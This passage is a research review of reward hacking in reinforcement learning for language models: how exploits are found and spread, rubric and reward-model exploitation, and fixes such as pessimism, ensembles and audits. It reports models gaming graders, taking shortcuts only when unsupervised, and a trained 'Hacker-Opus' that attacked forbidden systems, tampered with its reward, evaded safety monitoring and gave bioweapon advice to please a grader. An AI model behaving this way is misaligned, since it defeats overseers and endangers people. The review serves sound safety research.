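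At DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.001, the optimal policy would produce the exploit more often than the correct answer, even if the exploit had started out $10^{86}$ times rarer. With a penalty that weak, the main protection is that the policy may never sample the exploit.

### What more rollouts find

In a group of 16 rollouts, the exploit with a 1% share has a 15% chance of appearing at least once, and the correct answer has a 48% chance. With 64 rollouts, the chances rise to 47% and 93%.

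Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with two known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Using more rollouts per prompt, within a range of 16 to 64, made the onset earlier. But a step with 64 rollouts per prompt covers four times as many responses as one with 16, so an earlier onset doesn't necessarily mean the policy needed fewer responses to learn the exploit.

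How often a policy hacked before training did not determine the onset of hacking. Some policies that hacked more at first took longer to reach onset. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict the median onset for a larger one, with an average error of 11.3%. Using the simulator to order the problems let them train for 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

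In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a Qwen model with three billion parameters found an exploit through reinforcement learning without seeing any examples of it. A model with seven billion parameters learned to hack only after imitating examples. Its hacking rate was then 96.3% when it always chose the most likely token and 85.0% with more random sampling. Randomness can therefore help a policy find an exploit, but it can also make the policy use a learned exploit less consistently.

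Agents can also find exploits by trial and error without updating their parameters. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models that kept a record of their earlier games often played several before finding the exploit, then almost always used it again. Two other models never hacked in this setting.

A search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidates is especially likely to select exploits. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a search for cloud-scheduling programs in which genuine solutions reached scores of about 0.01, while hacked ones typically exceeded 0.015. One hacked program searched the running code for the evaluation functions and tried to use them to test candidates itself. The researchers discarded every program that scored above 0.015, a rule that would also discard any genuine solution above that score.

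### How an exploit spreads once the policy has it

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed a check that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and pays the same for both. Let $p$ be the probability that the check accepts a response, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are exploits. The log-odds $z$ of an exploit relative to a correct answer then change at the rate

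$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)^\top (s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2\Big]$$

where $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of exploits, correct answers and rejected answers. The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it grows as exploits become more common. The first term is positive when the update that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers.

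The simplest case has only three responses, each with its own adjustable score. The first term is then −1 and the second is $2q$, so the exploit becomes more likely relative to the correct answer only if it makes up more than half of the accepted responses. In the opening example without the preference bonus, $q$ is 0.2, so the exploit becomes relatively less likely.

Even with the bonus, the exploit falls behind at first. With a learning rate of 1, the average update raises the correct answer's score by 0.038 and the exploit's by 0.011, because the policy samples the correct answer four times as often. This changes once plain errors have almost disappeared. If the policy is correct 98% of the time and uses the exploit in the other 2%, the mean reward is 1.004. The correct answer earns less than this, so it becomes less likely. The exploit can then take over, but only if it still appears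 in the rollouts.

Moya and colleagues tested their theory in small simulations without the preference bonus. When exploits made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They also trained a small Qwen model to replace digits in a sequence, and checked only the last two digits of its answers. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was an exploit. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows how an exploit spreads rather than how a policy discovers one, because the model had first been trained to imitate a mixture of responses that included 30% exploits and 30% correct answers.

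More rollouts would not have revealed the exploits. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor can detect exploits from the check's results alone. They therefore audited accepted answers for correctness and adjusted the updates to make the exploits they found less likely, without slowing the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

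### Exploits that work on many prompts

When two responses earn the same reward, the KL formula preserves their starting odds for any value of $\beta$. At the optimum, exploits would therefore make up the same share of accepted answers as before training. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies why actual training departs from this result.

The researchers trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the check accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the check's overall error rate constant. Before reinforcement learning, the wrong answer made up 12.8% of accepted responses.

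After training, this share fell to 2.5% when each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64, it averaged 16.0%, but individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The difference was much larger with GRPO, where the share fell by about 10 percentage points in the first case and rose by about 66 in the second.

This happens because all the problems update the same parameters. When one problem's check accepts a wrong answer, that answer becomes more likely on other problems too, and a rejection makes it less likely. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network. Trying the same exploit on many prompts therefore spreads it if most of their checks accept it, but can suppress it if most don't.

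This also affects which flaws a developer should repair first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of accepted wrong answers. Removing a single wrong answer that was accepted everywhere left accuracy 8 percentage points higher than removing scattered ones, and 38 points higher at a larger learning rate.

A KL penalty counteracts both effects. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 returned exploits that worked on only one problem to their starting share but lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. These results may not carry over to large language models. The network had about 100,000 parameters, the researchers had taught it the exploits beforehand, and at the largest learning rates even exploits that worked on only one problem became more common.

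### When honest attempts need practice

A model may learn an exploit because it can't yet do the honest alternative reliably. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied models that judge whether a program is correct. The model earns $r$ if it calls the program buggy and gives an input on which a test confirms that it fails. Calling the program correct always earns $b$, because that answer isn't checked, so the model can bluff when the program is buggy.

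If the model's failing inputs work with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. The researchers predicted that honesty would survive when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

They tested this on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the bluff was to answer "I don't know". No run above the threshold ended in collapse. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation; dividing by it would move the threshold.

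Some runs just below the threshold survived too, because practice raised $p$. On one set of logic puzzles, $p$ was 0.77 before training and the ratio was 0.95. Honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as $p$ rose to about 0.87. In four control runs, the honest verdict earned $r$ at random, with the same average reward at the start, so getting better at honest attempts brought no extra reward. All four control runs collapsed.

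The policy therefore has to keep making honest attempts until they become good enough to compete. If they disappear first, it can no longer improve at them, and the collapse appears permanent. The collapsed models could still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle. A simple classifier fitted to the model's activations before reinforcement learning could still separate them.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest rewarding honest attempts generously at first and reducing the reward later. On harder puzzles with a ratio of 0.92, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% when they used the low reward from the start, but stayed at 67% or higher after an initial phase that rewarded only valid proofs. Too high a reward also did harm. At a ratio of 3, two code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

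### Overoptimization curves

Researchers measured a similar effect with learned reward models before they studied exploits of fixed checks in language models. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judges and optimized policies against other reward models trained on its preference labels. The gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then declined, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

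The same pattern appears without any training when a developer samples $N$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. A survey by Wang and colleagues cites a finding that an initial improvement followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of such methods.

Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data to the law. In a simplified model where response quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, they proved that the gain over the starting policy is at most

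$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2aM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $a$ the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Searching further from the starting policy therefore helps only up to a limit set by the preference data. More data raises the limit very slowly. If $a$ is 1, doubling the data from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by less than 3%.

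In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The law gives a limit on the benefit of further search but does not predict how much harm a particular exploit does.

The way a developer encourages variety also matters. Maximum-entropy training rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses but doesn't penalize it for moving away from the reference model. The optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the entropy bonus. It doesn't depend on the starting probabilities, so in the opening example the exploit is more likely than the correct answer at every value of $\alpha$. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), this kind of training quickly overoptimized a 2.8-billion-parameter model at higher learning rates, while training with a KL penalty remained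 stable.

### When the policy explores too little

A policy can also settle on an exploit because it never finds the intended solution. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of grid games for testing AI safety into text. They trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four games and measured both the observed reward used in training and a hidden score for the intended behaviour.

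In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models instead stepped on and off a single tile. For the two largest models, the observed reward settled at about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a penalized area, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. The models took the shortcut.

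The researchers attribute this to the models' initial competence. The models pursued the nearest reward immediately, and GRPO reinforced that behaviour before they had tried the alternatives. Each group contained only four rollouts, so a rare strategy had little chance of appearing.

Encouraging exploration did not solve the problem. In Absent Supervisor, prompting the model to consider unexplored areas made it try more routes at first, but the model returned to the shortcut after finding it. The exploits persisted with an entropy bonus of 0.01, and a bonus of 0.1 made the outputs incoherent.

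An entropy bonus acts on individual tokens, but a new route may require many unusual moves in a row. If a detour takes ten such moves, each with a probability of 20%, the policy completes it about once in 10 million attempts. Increasing each probability to 30% raises the rate only to about once in 170,000.

Finding the intended route would have had different effects in different games. In Island Navigation, where the observed reward and the hidden score are the same, many models headed for water because it ended the episode and stopped the penalty for each step. Reaching the goal earned much more, and the largest model learned to do so in one run. Better exploration would probably have helped here.

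In Boat Race, a much larger Qwen model completed laps without training on the game, but its reward was 24, barely above the exploit's 22. If training scored laps in the same way, GRPO would have done little to reinforce laps over the exploit, even after the agent found one. In Absent Supervisor, exploration could teach the agent to take the detour when a supervisor is present. Without a supervisor, the shortcut earns more, so a policy that had tried both routes would still choose it. Çağatan and Zhao describe the failures in all these games as exploration problems, but fixing those in Boat Race and Absent Supervisor also requires a better reward.

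### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

Pessimism is a way to search widely while distrusting high scores for unfamiliar responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its predictions are less accurate on unusual responses, so they subtract the prediction error from the score:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

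Here $\hat r$ is the reward-model score, $T$ contains the reward model's internal features, $P$ is the prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Curiosity methods instead use the same kind of error to reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations.

The researchers generated up to 512 answers per question and selected the one with the highest score. The table shows how often the selected answer was correct, both at the best number of answers and at 512. BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

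| Test | Score used for selection | Best result | With 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | Reward model with pessimism | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K | Pessimism alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| MATH-500 | Reward model with pessimism | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| MATH-500 | Pessimism alone | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3 | 1.7 |
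| BigBench-Hard | Reward model with pessimism | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| BigBench-Hard | Pessimism alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Pessimism reduced the damage from searching through more answers on all three tests. On the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that the reward model was a poor guide there. Yu and colleagues did not train a policy on the cautious score, and a policy trained on it could learn to write wrong answers that look familiar.

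*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea to training, using a penalty that lowers the reward when a response's internal features differ from those of the responses used for imitation.

Another approach is to treat the reward as uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic reward from a distribution of possible scores:

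$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Suppose two equally credible reward models score a response 1.2 and 0. The average is 0.6, but the pessimistic reward is 0.43 when the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 1 and 0.14 when it is 0.2. The method therefore penalizes disagreement more when the KL penalty is weaker. If both models score an exploit 1.2, its pessimistic reward is also 1.2, so the method cannot correct an error they share.

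Pessimism can also prevent a policy from learning a new solution. Suppose a group contains three familiar wrong answers that each score 0.3 and an unfamiliar correct answer that scores 0.9. If the correct answer has a prediction error of 1 and the others have none, a $\lambda$ of 0.6 lowers its score to 0.3, so all four scores are equal and the group provides no learning signal. A $\lambda$ of 0.8 lowers it to 0.1, and GRPO then makes the only correct answer less likely. Applying pessimism only to the preference score would preserve the check's reward for correct solutions that it accepts, but also for exploits of the check.

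### When exploration favours the exploit

Exploration favours the intended solution when that solution earns more total reward but the policy rarely samples it, as in Island Navigation. It favours the exploit when the exploit earns more, or when the same exploit works on most prompts. If both earn the same, the outcome depends on how often the policy samples each and how updates on other prompts affect them.

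The case for wider exploration is strongest on prompts the policy has not yet solved, because a new response may be the first correct one. That case can weaken during training as the policy solves more prompts. On a solved prompt, a response can stand out only through the second reward, the preference score, either by being a better answer or by exploiting a flaw in that score. Even a variety bonus restricted to accepted answers, such as DIVER's, would reward an unusual exploit that passes the check.

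## Do added rewards close exploits or open new ones?

When a policy exploits a reward, the obvious fix is to add another reward or penalty for whatever went wrong. This can fail if the new term doesn't measure the quality that is declining, or if the policy exploits the new term too. Two theorems limit what added terms can guarantee, and experiments with rubrics, images and groups of reward models show where added terms help in practice.

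### Why almost every substitute reward can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when it is safe to train on a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the true one. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected proxy reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if some pair of policies satisfies

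$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each room equally. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Counting the bedroom as well removes every such reversal, provided that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

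The reversals return if the robot can act at random. A policy of always cleaning the attic and nothing else earns 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time earns only 0.9 but is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, any two rewards are hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two such functions increase in different directions, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies close to the proxy's optimum are considered.

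A proxy with an added term is still a single reward function, so the theorem applies to it unchanged. Even a sound term can create a reversal. Suppose the kitchen is worth 3 to the owner, the other two rooms are worth 1 and 1.5, and the proxy gives one point for cleaning the kitchen. A robot that acts without randomness is then safe, because the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together. If the proxy also gives one point for each of the other rooms, cleaning those two scores higher than cleaning the kitchen, though the owner prefers the kitchen.

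The theorem shows only that a bad step exists, and Skalse and colleagues stress that training may never take it. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover language models, because no network can represent every possible distribution over responses. For any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists, but their method of constructing one starts from the true reward, which developers don't have.

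*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than a reference policy. By that standard, an added term can make a proxy safe without making it perfect.

### What happens to qualities outside the reward

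In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach a more specific result under stronger assumptions. They assume that people value $L$ qualities but the reward includes only $J$ of them, that all the qualities compete for a limited resource, and that each has a minimum value. If optimization converges, every quality left out of the reward ends at its minimum, because lowering it frees resources for a rewarded one.

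A second theorem concerns the total harm. It assumes that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, if at least one omitted quality can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes the total value below any chosen level.

Their example is a recommendation system with four qualities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four qualities, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose each quality starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below zero. If the system fully optimizes an equally weighted sum of $J$ qualities, each of those reaches $10/\sqrt{J}$ and the others drop to zero. The total is then 10 with one rewarded quality, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. In this example, each added reward term reduces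 the loss from the starting total, but the system avoids a loss only when all four qualities are rewarded.

A response to a prompt has a similar constraint, because every added fact makes it less concise. Real training, however, stops after a limited number of steps and may include a KL penalty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either holding the omitted qualities at their current levels or repeatedly replacing the proxy with the qualities that currently matter most. Dynalize's changing list of penalties resembles the second remedy. A KL penalty only loosely resembles the first, because it limits the change in probabilities and not in any particular quality.

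An added term can also reward a step on the way to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for an intermediate goal can keep an agent there when it can stay indefinitely but can reach the more valuable final goal only occasionally. For example, if the final goal gives a reward of 100 but is reachable only once in 1,000 steps, it averages 0.1 per step. A reward of 5 per step for staying at the intermediate goal gives 50 times as much. The targets in CoastRunners had this effect. The danger is smaller when a response can earn an auxiliary reward only once.

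### Rubrics that reward what a response includes

A rubric adds many reward terms at once, so it helps test whether having more terms leaves fewer gaps to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong grader. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields. The panel's verdicts were not part of the training reward.

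Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. They then measured how much of that credit the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Exploitation rates for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also rose by about 25 percentage points under the weak grader.

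The strong grader also helped on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. From a starting score of 0.214, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 and fell back to 0.277, while the policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.316.

A better grader can't correct for qualities that the rubric omits. To look for such omissions, the researchers had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the original model, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The same three models judged both ways, so the disagreement came from what they were asked to assess. The table shows their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the change on HealthBench prompts.

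| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The pattern fits the theory of omitted qualities. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, responses went from satisfying 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the criteria on errors and unwanted content to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Safety disclaimers increased more than any other category, yet the safety rating fell slightly.

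The policy's factual correctness rating could have fallen without a larger share of its claims being false. For a given prompt, responses that satisfied more inclusive criteria made more claims and more errors, but their error rate was no higher. The judges used a scale that counted individual errors, and they were instructed to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. A reader who values coverage might therefore disagree with the overall rating. Human experts had checked the panel's grading of individual criteria, but not these comparisons of whole responses.

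HealthBench scores rose during training even though judges without a rubric rated the trained model lower on the same prompts. Inclusive criteria account for 76.1% of HealthBench's weight, so an outside benchmark can omit the same things as the training rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without an outside panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and measure how much less likely those responses become when they remove the rubric from the prompt. This gap closely tracked the panel's rubric scores and stopped shrinking when the policy trained with the weak grader stopped improving. But the gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it cannot detect harm to a quality the rubric leaves out.

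The same limit applies to some newer work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of criteria at each training step and compares the training grader with a stronger one from another model family. That comparison can reveal undeserved credit on the listed criteria, but not missing criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give a grader known biases to observe when the policy starts to exploit each one.

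### Refusals and invented visual evidence

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding reward terms more directly in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward scored the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A second added keyword matching against a reference answer. A third also rewarded mentions of visual evidence, again checked by keywords, and penalised invented details.

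A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results and was not part of the training reward for this task. The table shows the hacking rate, the percentage of responses that Qwen3-VL-235B classified as reward hacking, on questions with a clear right decision.

| Reward | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Form and answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
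| Form, answer and evidence | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

With the form-only reward, models refused harmless questions. Rewarding a matching answer addressed that failure, and hacking fell at every model size. Adding the evidence term then raised hacking by two to three points at all four sizes, because a model could earn that reward by naming objects without using the image. Hacking was more common on ambiguous questions, reaching 48.1% for the smallest model with the form-only reward.

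Yao and colleagues also measure the reward–oracle gap, which is the average change in the judge's quality score, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the model before reinforcement learning. The worse rate is the share of responses whose score fell. For the 32B model, the average score fell by 0.64 with the form-only reward, and 54.9% of responses scored lower. With answer matching, the average score rose by 0.22, but 26.4% of responses still scored lower.

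The newly rewarded failure rate is the hacking rate among responses that earn more reward than the earlier model's response to the same prompt. Suppose 40 of 100 responses are hacks, and 30 of those hacks are among the 50 responses whose reward rose. The hacking rate is 40%, but the newly rewarded failure rate is 60%. The researchers found that the second rate was higher than the first in several runs, and conclude that training creates failures. The difference shows that reward gains are concentrated on hacks, but the measure doesn't account for whether the earlier response was also a hack. The fall in quality scores is better evidence that training caused harm.

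In an extreme test, the reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. In the worst runs, the policy produced almost nothing but that phrase. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% for GRPO and 67% to 68% for RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If only one response in a group of eight uses the phrase, its advantage is 6 with RLOO and 2.65 with GRPO. With equal learning rates, RLOO therefore pushes the policy towards the phrase more than twice as hard. Because the reward was explicitly for using the phrase, the test shows how fast a policy learns a bad reward, but not how it would discover a hidden flaw.

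The researchers argue that an evidence term helps if its checker is reliable. On questions about charts, they replaced keyword matching with a vision-language model as the checker, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. But the task changed along with the checker, and the same model supplied the new training signal and evaluated the results, so a policy that had learned to satisfy the model's biases would also appear to hack less.

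### When several reward models share an error

Another common fix is to score every response with several reward models instead of one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) on summaries and assistant conversations. For each task and model size, they built 25 reward models by training each of five separately pretrained networks five times on the same preference data, with different random seeds.

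The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about responses selected for high reward. When choosing the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. An ensemble can use such disagreements to correct individual models' errors. The researchers combined five models by taking the mean score, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. If one model gives a bad response 2 points and the other four give it 0, these methods produce scores of 0.4, 0 and −0.4. If all five give it 2 points, every method returns 2.

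If each model's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in the average of $n$ models has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With five models and uncorrelated errors, this is 0.45σ. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.77σ, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.71σ.

In the experiments, ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles of separately pretrained networks did better than those whose members shared a pretrained network. Outputs were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and by a PaLM 2 language model that had not seen those preferences. But policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. Using different random seeds can't remove a bias that comes from the preference data. Training for factual accuracy made summaries too short,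 training for summary quality made them too long, and training for helpfulness produced formulaic answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit when language models judged solutions to school mathematics problems without an answer key. A group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell, as it had with one evaluator. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that repeatedly updating the evaluator may not solve this either, because the policy and evaluator can develop the same blind spots.

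### Which successes hold up

Claims that an added signal worked are most convincing when the signal covered the quality that was failing and a judge outside the training reward confirmed the improvement. The evidence varies considerably:

| Added signal | Covered the failing quality? | Confirmed from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for non-Chinese translations (Ichihara and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, by GPT-4o-mini |
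| Answer matching for image questions (Yao and colleagues) | Yes, through keywords | Yes, at all four model sizes |
| Penalties written during training (Baldo and colleagues) | Yes, for habits the proposer noticed | By two other judges for counselling, but not for stories |
| Rules extracted from preferences (Wang and Xiong) | Unclear, as brevity may explain some of the gain | Yes, by language models |
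| Fixed penalties on medical questions (Tarek and Beheshti) | Only for the listed habits | No, the same detectors measured hacking |

The clearest successes addressed a specific, easily recognised failure. Reshaping the existing scores, as the log-sigmoid transformation does, can stop a high score on one reward from making up for a low score on another, but it adds no information about a quality that none of the rewards measures.

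For the rubric experiment, the natural fix would be to add a criterion for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding such negative criteria or changing the weights, but tested neither. The new criterion would also need enough weight. Training raised the medical policy's total rubric score by 13.5 percentage points. Suppose all of that gain came from longer answers, and that the original model would pass the new criterion while the trained one would fail it. If the criterion carried 5% of the total weight, the trained model would lose 5 points on it but still gain 12.8 on the others. Longer answers would stop raising the total score only if conciseness carried about 12% of the weight, which is more than the rubrics gave to all errors and unwanted content together.

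## Does behaviour learned under one reward spread to tasks scored by another?

An added reward term directly affects only the responses it scores. When tests score the programs and a preference model scores the conversations, the preference model never scores a program that cheats its tests. NVIDIA's training stages showed that skills still spread between such tasks, and conduct might too. A model that learns to cheat on code could become less honest in conversation, or learning good conduct in conversation could make it cheat less on code.

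### Misconduct that appears when a grader is present

*Emergent misalignment* is when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated settings. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts the best-known case, from 2025. Owain Evans and co-authors trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and the model then advised a bored user to try expired medications and suggested theft and violence as ways to make money. In a follow-up, a model trained to use nineteenth-century names for birds also expressed nineteenth-century views about women.

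In those experiments, the researchers chose the behaviour that the model learned. Reward hacking that a model discovers during training may have a similar effect. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) cites an Anthropic paper from November 2025, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, as evidence that it does. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the same paper for the risk that reward hacking leads to sabotage of research.

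A later Anthropic experiment found a narrower effect. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments, each a task together with the system that scores it. The environments came from Anthropic's production training, and the researchers knew that all 80 were open to reward hacking. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible stand-in for one from a real training run in which the developer had not worked hard to prevent and detect hacking.

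In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus attacked systems that the instructions put off limits, even after describing them as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, tried to get around safety monitoring, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. In its written reasoning during these actions, it expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

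Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader, or where misconduct would not have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. But Anthropic could get it to help by adding a prompt about grading and making a grader clearly visible.

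The misconduct was absent from the checkpoint that this training started from, but the same amount of reinforcement learning on sound environments might also have caused some of it. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese trade-press article, reports that Anthropic saw no comparable behaviour in its released models. This makes reward hacking a more likely cause, although those models probably differ from Hacker-Opus in other ways.

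The share of flawed tasks was also unusually high, since Anthropic had confirmed or judged all 80 environments to be hackable. When it froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April 2026 and reviewed them, it found faults in just over 10%, and some of those were broken tasks or wrong settings rather than openings for hacking. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far misconduct would spread if one task in ten were flawed. Anthropic warns against treating reward hacking as the only cause of misalignment. ITmedia reports that the company's first analysis of real incidents involving its models also points to recklessness, a tendency to explain away contrary evidence, and badly designed evaluations.

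It is unclear why hacking spread less beyond its original setting than insecure code did. Astral Codex Ten draws a possible explanation from work by Evans and co-authors. When a user asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class, the model could comply without becoming worse in general. Passing the task may have given Hacker-Opus a similar excuse, and so kept cheating from changing how it behaved elsewhere. But the two experiments used different models, tasks and training methods, any of which could explain the difference. A better test would train two copies of one model on the same hackable tasks, with prompts that mention the grader for only one copy.

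The difference between the two Anthropic papers means that evidence of behaviour spreading widely in one training run cannot be assumed to hold for another. This difference is not a dispute between rival groups, since three of the four researchers behind Hacker-Opus also worked on the November 2025 paper.

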